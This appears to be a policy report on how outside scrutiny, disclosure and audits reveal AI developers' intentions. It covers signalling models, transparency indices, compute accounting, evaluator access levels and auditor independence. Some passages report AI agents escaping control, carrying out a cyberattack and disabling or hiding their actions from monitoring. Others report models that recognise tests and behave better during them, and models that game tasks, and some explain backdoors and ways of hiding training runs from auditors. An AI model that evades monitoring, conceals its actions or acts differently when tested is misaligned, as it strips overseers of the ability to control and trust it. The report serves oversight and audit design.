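Well-meaning companies also make dangerous mistakes, so adverse findings can embarrass them too. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in a pilot separate from their review of the attack. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, as CNA reported when the two organisations published a summary in October.

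A company's disclosures can also end up in court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office said OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance.

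Some of the evidence came from OpenAI itself, which had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring, and a research report it published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published. Bonta says OpenAI's "lack of transparency"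 is why nobody knows how far the problem extends, and his office says the company has left detailed questions unanswered.

California is suing for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each alleged violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, though it might count differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models, which could cost far more.

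In September, two months before the suit, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which it promised to err on the side of transparency, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The suit might lead a competitor to keep quiet about its own incidents, though silence offers limited protection. Outsiders had discovered some of the attacks by OpenAI's agents, and Bonta's office had already served the company with a subpoena. Bonta was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

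California's two main accusations, endangering the public and misleading it, would affect benign and ill-intentioned developers differently. A developer can endanger the public while meaning well, so an honest company that reports its accidents may be penalized more for endangerment than a dishonest one that conceals them. The accusation of misleading the public depends on whether a company's statements matched what it knew, so a truthful developer has less to fear from it.

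Concern about these drawbacks can also affect what evaluators write. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

### Whether cheaper scrutiny signals less

If expense makes a signal credible, then making scrutiny cheaper might seem to weaken it. That happens only when the risk of exposure is too small to deter an ill-intentioned developer by itself. Take the same values again:

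- With a 30% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 9. At a common cost of 12, both types refuse. At a cost of 4, a benign developer gains 6 and accepts, while an ill-intentioned one expects to lose 3 and refuses. Cheaper scrutiny creates a signal where there was none.
- With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 3. At a common cost of 8, only the benign developer accepts. At a cost of 4, both do, and the signal disappears.

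Making scrutiny less burdensome also makes refusal more informative. Suppose that 70 of 100 developers are benign and that 10% of the ill-intentioned ones accept scrutiny. If half the benign developers refuse in order to protect their secrets, a developer that refuses is still 56% likely to be benign. If better protection leads 90% of benign developers to accept, that probability falls to 21%. The probability that a developer that accepts is benign rises only from 92% to 95%.

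Several safeguards can reduce leaks without necessarily hiding anything from evaluators. In the pilot at OpenAI, the researchers had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. Companies can also provide secure reading rooms, or let evaluators examine a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Privacy-preserving computation could protect more. Evaluators could run a confidential test on a confidential model inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, without either side seeing the other's data. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove a statement about its training data without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. Enclaves, for instance, still require everyone involved to be online at the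 same time.

The pilot showed that evaluators can find serious technical flaws despite escorts and company devices, but hidden plans may be harder to find. An employee is unlikely to report wrongdoing in front of a company escort, and a log of the files that evaluators open, kept to prevent theft, would show a dishonest company where they were looking. If evaluators may see only what their task requires, the company can limit what they see by defining the task narrowly. A zero-knowledge proof covers only the statement being proved, so it does not solve the completeness problem, because the company may have other models or data that it never declared. Safeguards like these can reduce leaks but also make wrongdoing harder to expose, which weakens the signal.

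### What companies gain

Scrutiny also gives companies expertise that an ill-intentioned developer would want too, which offsets some of the burden of opening up. The pilot gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report, and the company says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this. Under the November agreements, researchers from the AI company Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

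Opening up can also bring political and commercial benefits, whatever a company's intentions. OpenAI said the agreements would help it meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that President Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026. It announced them the same week that California sued. Companies might also hope for lighter regulation, or for contracts with customers who want independent assurance.

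If they are worth 3 to both types of developer, they reduce a common cost of 4 to a net cost of 1. In the running example, this raises the chance of exposure needed to deter an ill-intentioned developer from 20% to 30%. If they are worth more than 4, both types would accept scrutiny that could expose nothing, even if it earned them no extra trust.

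## Publishing compute use and internal practices, and what silence tells

A developer can also be open without giving outsiders access, by publishing facts about itself such as the computing power ("compute") used for a model or how its staff use unreleased models. Every developer leaves out some of these facts. Economists have argued that observers should treat such silence as bad news, but much of the later work on disclosure explains why silence is usually harder to interpret.

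### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. It assumes disclosure costs nothing and is verifiable, so a seller can withhold information but cannot lie. Under those conditions, every seller except the worst discloses.

Suppose the quality of developers' safeguards is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score, and customers pay according to the quality they expect. If nobody discloses, customers expect the average, 50, so every developer above 50 earns more by disclosing. Once they do, customers know that the silent developers score between 0 and 50 and expect 25 from them, so developers above 25 disclose too. The expected quality of the silent developers falls to 12.5 and keeps halving, and after ten rounds it is below 0.1. Customers who foresee all this treat silence as a 0 from the start, so even a developer with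 a score of 3 publishes it.

If disclosure always worked like this, observers could infer little about a developer's intent from its decision to disclose, because ill-intentioned developers would disclose for the same reason as benign ones. Observers would learn only from the contents of the disclosures.

### Costly disclosure

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. If publishing costs each developer 10, for example because competitors learn from what it publishes, a developer discloses only if its score minus 10 is more than customers expect from a silent one. At first they expect 50, so only developers above 60 disclose. The process then slows down and stops early:

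| Round | Who stays silent if disclosure is free | Who stays silent if disclosure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 50 | Below 60 |
| 2 | Below 25 | Below 40 |
| 3 | Below 12.5 | Below 30 |
| 4 | Below 6.25 | Below 25 |
| In the end | Only the worst | Below 20 |

Disclosure stops at a score of 20 because customers expect an average of 10 from developers that score between 0 and 20, and a developer that scores exactly 20 is also left with 10 after paying the cost of disclosure. In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 nobody discloses and silence carries no information.

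In the table, every developer loses the same amount by disclosing. If the best developers also have the most valuable secrets, some of them will stay silent along with the worst, and customers should judge silence less harshly than the table implies.

### Information the sender may not have

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that receivers often cannot tell whether a silent sender has anything to disclose. Suppose only half of the developers have measured their safeguards, and the others cannot prove that they haven't. A developer with a poor score can then pass for one that has no score. In the same example, with free disclosure, developers that know they score below about 41 stay silent, and customers correctly expect a score of about 41 from any silent developer. Even if 90% of developers have measured their safeguards, those that score below about 24 can still stay silent and pass for developers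 that haven't.

Developers may also avoid a test if they would have to publish the result. Suppose a regulator allows a model onto the market when its expected quality is at least 40. An untested model has an expected quality of 50, so the regulator allows it. If the developer tests the model and has to publish the score, there is a 40% chance that the score will keep it off the market. A developer that only wants to sell the model will skip the test.

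These excuses explain silence about accidents much better than silence about plans, since a developer's leaders must know whether they are running a large secret project. Silence about such a project is therefore more suspicious, as long as an honest answer would do the developer little harm.

### Receivers who trust too much

The unravelling argument also depends on receivers being sceptical. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either show it to a receiver or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for an accurate guess, while senders earned more for a high one. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should show it, and receivers should guess 1 when they see a blank.

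Senders with high numbers disclosed them, but those with low numbers often left the message blank. Receivers who saw a blank guessed too high, unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, senders accurately predicted what receivers would guess, so withholding low numbers made sense. For example, if only senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and do so equally often, the right guess is 1.5. If receivers guess 2, a sender with a 1 gains a point by staying silent and a sender with a 2 loses nothing.

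People who read AI companies' safety documents probably get even less feedback than these receivers did. They may never find out what a company left out, so they have little chance to learn from experience to be suspicious of omissions.

### When the ability to disclose does harm

A sender may be better off if it cannot prove anything. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker chooses how hard to attack. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's:

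| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the attacker knows nothing about the defender's strength, its average payoff is 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack. It therefore chooses the minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2.

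Now suppose an AI adviser that knows the defender's strength and wants to help can publish proof of it. When the defender is strong, the adviser publishes the proof, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. If the adviser could commit in advance to silence, the defender would keep its average of 2. Without that commitment, the adviser always has a reason to publish when the defender is strong.

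If the AI companies that guard their models best all publish audits of their defences, thieves could infer that the companies that don't publish are easier targets. A company that publishes nothing may then have weak security, but its silence is little evidence of whether it means harm. Giving the audits to a trusted reviewer instead of the public would reduce this risk of theft.

### What AI developers publish

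The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades the developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe its third and latest edition, from December 2025, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They set 100 yes-or-no criteria: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Nine concern compute. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those submitted reports on their own practices, and the team gathered information about the other six itself, partly with an AI agent.

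The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may reflect stricter marking, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the criteria and raised the bar for several of them. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* records that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

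Some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6 × 10²³ operations and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it reported neither, although its overall score of 66 was still among the three highest.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the ranking. If unravelling were at work, companies there would keep disclosing more to distinguish themselves from those below. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses. These customers may ask more questions before they buy, which would make them more like the sceptical receivers in the theory.

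Training compute and training data are among the subjects companies are most secretive about. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces the change at OpenAI, which described GPT-3 in a long research paper, withheld GPT-4's architecture and training compute, and has documented its later models in a mix of system cards, launch posts and web pages. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reviewed 39 models and gave them average documentation scores of 97% for architecture and properties but 11.5% for compute and energy.

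Even developers that let anyone download their models often say little about compute. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 such releases against 24 of the Index's criteria, and only two met the criterion on compute for the final training run. Some reports gave chip hours or a compute budget without explaining how the developer calculated the figure or which stage of training it covered. The paper also compared 24 pairs of successive releases. The later release met fewer criteria in 11 pairs and more in six, with 38 disclosures lost and 28 gained across all pairs. A disclosure counted as lost if the new model's documents no longer gave the information, even if the old document was still online.

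Developers publish more about their safety tests. Most release results from tests of their models' abilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often omit the detail outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap can inflate scores. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and listed safety and security practices among the subjects the public lacks information about.

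A company can also use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears about it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warns that employees could misuse such a model or thieves could steal it, and that a test just before release comes too late to prevent either. METR wants developers to publish their rules for building and using unreleased models, and to protect whistleblowers so that outsiders have some assurance that companies follow those rules. It accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and does not ask companies to share everything.

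*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes that developers may defend limited transparency on grounds of safety, security or privacy.

An observer learns little from a developer's silence, as from a refusal of scrutiny, when most benign developers do the same. Suppose again that an observer thinks a developer is benign with probability 0.7. If 95% of benign developers and 99% of ill-intentioned ones keep their training compute secret, silence lowers that probability only to 0.69. If custom or law led all but 20% of benign developers to disclose their compute, the same silence would lower it to 0.32. Near-universal secrecy about compute therefore makes it harder to identify developers that have a particular reason to hide theirs.

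### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and published in late November 2026, reports a measure that the company had previously kept private. It gives results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen, and lower is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

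OpenAI acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer view of its position, but says the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. It proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi thanks the company for publishing the figures even though doing so put it at a real disadvantage. The graph also covers an unreleased model, so the public learned something about what OpenAI had in-house.

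The figures have serious limits as a disclosure. OpenAI measured them on its own internal code, so most readers cannot check them, although Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same dataset and got 0.819, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. OpenAI's figures also cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although they came out almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress between them came mostly from later stages of training. Microsoft's AI chief says scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This also hinders unravelling, since readers who cannot rank the companies that publish a score have little basis for judging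 the ones that don't.

The release is weaker evidence of intent than the developer's sacrifice suggests. In the acceptance model, helping competitors only adds to the common cost, and the exposure probability is close to zero because a plan to harm people would not change how well a model predicts code. A developer whose figures are improving quickly may also want investors and customers to see them, whatever its aims.

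### What a compute figure can reveal

OpenAI's post does not include the amount of compute used to train its models, which would show outsiders the scale of the company's effort. The compute for a training run is roughly the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but averages 40% of that in practice. The run then takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who knows this figure can judge whether the model is among the largest in the industry and whether a competitor could afford to copy it.

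Scale is an imperfect guide to ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. For this reason, one METR employee, quoted by thezvi and speaking only for themselves, considers perplexity a much better basis for common limits than compute alone.

A compute figure does not show what the compute is for, because the chips perform the same kinds of operations and draw the same power whether the developer is training a model to find drugs or to break into computers. A figure can help expose a hidden project if it covers everything the company does and leaves a large amount of computing unexplained. The figure for a single training run is too narrow for this. The Index has separate criteria for the final run, for all the compute that went into a model including experiments, and for how a company divides its compute among teams. The last is the most useful to an observer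 looking for a secret project.

### How to check a compute figure

Readers can check the arithmetic against energy use. If each of the 10,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the 90-day run uses about 30 million kilowatt-hours. A developer that claimed to have used a tenth of that electricity for the same run would have to explain the difference.

AI21 Labs' figures from 2024 pass a rough version of this test. Its 6 × 10²³ operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours work out at 220 to 290 billion operations per joule, and the chips in the example manage about 290 billion. But AI21 supplied both figures, so the test shows only that they are consistent with each other. A stronger check would use records that another business keeps, such as a chip seller's invoices, an electricity supplier's meter readings or a cloud company's bills. To falsify the figure,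 the developer would then need that business's help or would have to tamper with its records.

Which emissions figure a developer publishes also matters. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) calls Meta the most transparent developer on training emissions, because it publishes chip hours, hardware type and emissions for each release of its Llama models. For Llama 3.3, Meta reports 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the local electricity grid, and effectively zero after counting its purchases of renewable power. Both figures follow accepted accounting methods, but no one could estimate the chips' electricity use from the zero alone.

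### The completeness problem for compute

Checking a declared training run is much easier than showing that there was no other. This is the completeness problem, and for compute the natural approach is to account for every chip. Suppose records show that the developer owns 30,000 chips, which makes 2.7 million chip-days over the 90 days. It accounts for them as follows:

| Declared use | Chip-days |
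|---|---|
| Final training run | 900,000 |
| Serving customers | 1,200,000 |
| Experiments | 400,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 200,000 |

The idle chips could have trained a secret model with about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a fifth of the declared model's compute. Electricity records would help rule this out, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones. If an idle chip draws a third as much power as a busy one, the secret run would add about 5% to the electricity bill, so the auditor's own estimate of the bill would need a margin of error smaller than 5%.

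The developer could evade this check by declaring the secret run under "serving customers", since those chips are expected to be busy. The auditor would then have to compare the 1.2 million chip-days with customers' bills, or examine software logs of what the chips were running. Either would reveal far more about the business than a published total, with the drawbacks described in the previous section.

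The accounts also cover only the chips that the auditor knows about. A developer could rent others through a subsidiary, spread the work over several cloud companies or buy used chips from a seller that keeps poor records. Each supplier can confirm only its own sales, so the auditor can't rule out other suppliers this way. The auditor could instead ask every large chip maker and cloud company for a list of its customers, but this would take wide cooperation or legal powers. States that want to check each other's computing face the same difficulty.

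Even good compute accounts would miss small projects. Adapting an existing model to a harmful use can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, and an employee who misuses a finished model needs even less. In the example, a project that used 1,000 chip-days would be under 0.04% of the total, far below any realistic margin of error. Complete accounts could therefore be good evidence that there was no second training run on the scale of the declared one, but they would be almost no evidence that nobody plans to misuse the declared model.

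Unravelling offers little help with undeclared projects, because outsiders can only hold an omission against a developer if they know something is missing. A customer can see that "training compute" has been left blank, but nobody outside the company knows to ask about a secret project. Publishing the total number of chips, with an explanation of what all of them were doing, would at least let outsiders notice some of what is missing.

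## How much different depths of access can reveal

So far, this report has assumed a value for the exposure probability, q. In practice, q depends on what outsiders are allowed to inspect, how long they have, and whether they are free to report what they find.

### What testers can do with a model

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three depths. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the reasoning the model writes before answering. The developer can make this access more useful by switching off the model's safety filters or supplying a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testers can then see what the model can do beyond what it does for the public.

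The main difficulty for testers who can only send prompts to a model is that they can't try every prompt. Suppose a developer builds in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret eight-digit code. There are 100 million possible codes, so a tester who tried a million would have a 1% chance of finding the right one, and most testers would have no reason to try codes.

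Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and often permission to train the model further on the testers' own data. If a model produces a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who collects 1,000 answers will miss it about 90% of the time. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is even if it never appears. A little further training on relevant examples can also expose an ability that the model conceals or refuses to use.

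White-box access gives testers full access to a model, including the numbers it computes as it works through a prompt. Testers can search these numbers for patterns that accompany lying, or change them and watch what the model does. On models whose weights are public, such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

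The paper combines these depths with information and time to define three access levels:

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box testing, with filters off and unrestricted versions available | The model's standing instructions and tools, topics in its training data, its safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
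| AL2 | Grey-box testing, including further training | Also how the company ran its own tests and configured the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box testing | Also full internal test reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They think companies could offer AL2 now. Some testers have had only a week, which is too short even for AL1.

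Having more of one kind of access does not reliably make up for lacking another. A tester with a complete description of the training data would still struggle to find a backdoor by prompting, and a tester with only three days of white-box access would not have time to use most of it.

One possible standard for evaluators' access is what the company's own staff can see. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules that would give the European Commission's evaluators every level of access that a developer gives its employees. An evaluator with less access than the staff has to trust them about whatever it can't see.

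### From one model to the whole company

Even AL3 covers only the models the company hands over. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an "abstraction error" when an auditor's conclusion is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. The public version of a model may be well controlled while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. A company may also change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the system in use is no longer the one the auditors examined.

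The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a company can support. The levels do not grade the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion the auditor could reach | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Anything the company hides on purpose |
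| AAL-2, moderate | Months with one or more systems, internal records and staff interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its own rules for this release | Secret training runs, faults in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with all models and the authority to examine anything | The company has made no undeclared training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, doctored chips |
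| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams and unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even if it tried to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Finding mistakes is much easier than finding deception. Suppose a company has 200 records of release decisions, and 10 of them show that managers overrode a safety rule. An auditor who reads 20 records at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If the company has kept those 10 out of the archive, the auditor will not find any of them even by reading every record that remains.

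At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they check much of it directly, but assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors can catch most concealment, but they still assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent, so a company determined to cheat would try to undermine those assumptions.

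Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand that. Its auditors would use logs that reveal any later alteration, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay rewards to whistleblowers who report undeclared computing power. Several independently chosen teams would check the same claims, and other specialists would try to defeat the checks. The paper borrows this standard from arms control, where each side must expect that the other may have a state's resources for cheating.

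According to the paper, AAL-3 was very difficult at best in January 2026, and AAL-4 was infeasible. AAL-3 needs a reliable way to account for a company's computing power, which is technically hard, as the hidden training run showed. It also needs auditors who can stay for years, funding that doesn't come from the company under audit, and an oversight body that can inspect the auditors. AAL-4 adds hardware that can prove what it has been running and software that has been mathematically proved correct. The paper estimated that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but it described both dates as uncertain.

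Its rough cost estimates are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. These sums are small for a leading developer. Exposing secrets to auditors is probably the larger part of the burden that any audited developer would bear.

### What a clean result adds

When both types of developer accept scrutiny, an observer can tell them apart only by the findings. Suppose a benign developer always gets a clean result, while an ill-intentioned one gets one with probability 1 − q. If p is again the prior probability that the developer is benign, the probability after a clean result is p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

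A clean result raises a prior of 0.7 to 0.77 if q is 0.3, and to 0.96 if q is 0.9. A rival with a prior of 0.2 moves to 0.26 after the weaker inspection and to 0.71 after the stronger one.

Repeating a weak inspection can help a lot. An ill-intentioned developer has a 70% chance of passing one inspection with q = 0.3, but only a 17% chance of passing five if each has an independent chance of catching it. Five clean results raise the belief that the developer is benign from 0.7 to 0.93.

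That calculation fails if the inspectors share a blind spot. If all five send similar prompts to the same model, and the plan involves a different model, the other four will miss whatever the first one misses, so the belief stays at 0.77. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose this kind of inspection can't detect half of all harmful plans, and each inspection has a 60% chance of catching any of the others. One inspection still has a q of 0.3, but five clean results raise the belief only to 0.82, and a hundred would barely raise it further. A second method, such as reading the company's computing records, would help more than a sixth round of prompts.

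A developer that controls publication can make even independent inspections uninformative. Suppose it privately commissions five inspections with q = 0.3 and publishes one clean report. An ill-intentioned developer will get at least one clean report more than 99% of the time, so an observer who knows about this practice should stay at 0.7. Observers therefore need to know how many inspections took place as well as what the published ones found.

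### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

An assessor who finds a problem but does not report it exposes nothing. If an assessor has a 50% chance of finding a harmful plan and a 60% chance of reporting it once found, the probability of exposure, q, is 0.3. This is the same as for an assessor who has only a 30% chance of finding the plan but always reports what they find. The assessor's independence therefore matters as much as their access.

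The best evidence on this comes from industrial pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year experiment in 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have their emissions audited every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a different system. For these factories:

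- the researchers assigned the auditors at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technicians measured some of the same chimneys again to check the readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

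A pass under the old audits was almost worthless as evidence that a factory met the limit. If 59 of 100 factories exceeded the limit and the 7 that auditors reported were among them, then 52 of the 93 that passed were also over it. A pass lowered the chance that a factory was over the limit only from 59% to 56%. If the new system removed 80% of those false passes, the chance for a factory that passed would fall to about 20%. The auditors visited the same kind of factory with the same right of entry under both systems.

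The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. AI evaluation would also be harder to reform this way. Few people could repeat a specialised test of a model's knowledge of biology, whereas a second technician can remeasure a chimney in an afternoon. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified assessors. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, points out that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

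AI evaluators have ties to the companies they evaluate, though these are often looser than an auditor's ties to a paying client. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. According to The Decoder, AVERI, the institute where Brundage now works on auditing, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described these donors as people who want more accountability, which is plausible, though a sceptical rival might doubt it.

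*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that assessors disclose such ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also recommends standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into, which resembles the Gujarat arrangement. The proposal is modeled on TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began with steam boilers. A fund would make an assessor's income less dependent on any one company's goodwill, but the assessor would still need that company's permission to see its models.

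### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to set some of these terms themselves. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch speakers came from METR, SecureBio, Transluce and other evaluation groups, published AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation covers. Depending on the test, they should also receive the model's standing instructions, information about its training, its known vulnerabilities and the company's earlier test results. If customers will be able to train the model further, evaluators should be able to do so too. Independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days, according to the standard. The standard also lists questions that evaluators can answer publicly about the conditions of the evaluation and their own conflicts of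 interest.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, bases its own rules on AEF-1 and applies them to every assessment. Its disclosure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra records that SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days, that SecureBio narrowed its assessment, and that it then got only four. A reader who knows this can give a clean result less weight.

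Disclosure does not give evaluators the power to refuse bad terms, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this. An evaluator that insisted on 20 days might lose the work to one that didn't. The rules are also unsettled in Europe, where the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts in June how independent and qualified outside evaluators should have to be.

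### From a model's behaviour to its maker's aims

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much about a model's behaviour outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that each step from a model to a larger system to many interacting agents adds sources of variation. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that developers are therefore losing the ability to test how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

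Testing is still useful. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers test results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

But these conclusions are about models, and a developer's plan to harm people may leave no trace in the model that testers receive. The developer can use another version, or the plan may only need a capable model that follows instructions. Suppose such a plan would leave a trace in the tested model 20% of the time, and excellent testers would find the trace in 90% of those cases. Testing would then expose the plan with probability 0.18, and a clean result would raise an observer's belief that the developer is benign from 0.7 to just 0.74. Even perfect testing would raise it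 only to 0.745.

A finding against the model is also ambiguous about its maker's intent. If testers discover that a model is very good at breaking into computers, its maker may have wanted a weapon, or may have trained it to write software, with this ability as a by-product. An auditor could better tell these apart by asking who requested the training data, which teams received the computing power and what managers wrote when they approved the project.

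## Testing by government institutes before release

Government institutes usually test one model at a time. Their tests can help show whether a developer describes its models truthfully, but how much they show depends on the terms under which the developer provides the models.

### One test from start to finish

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking skills and published the results within two weeks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI later described the evaluation as pre-deployment testing.

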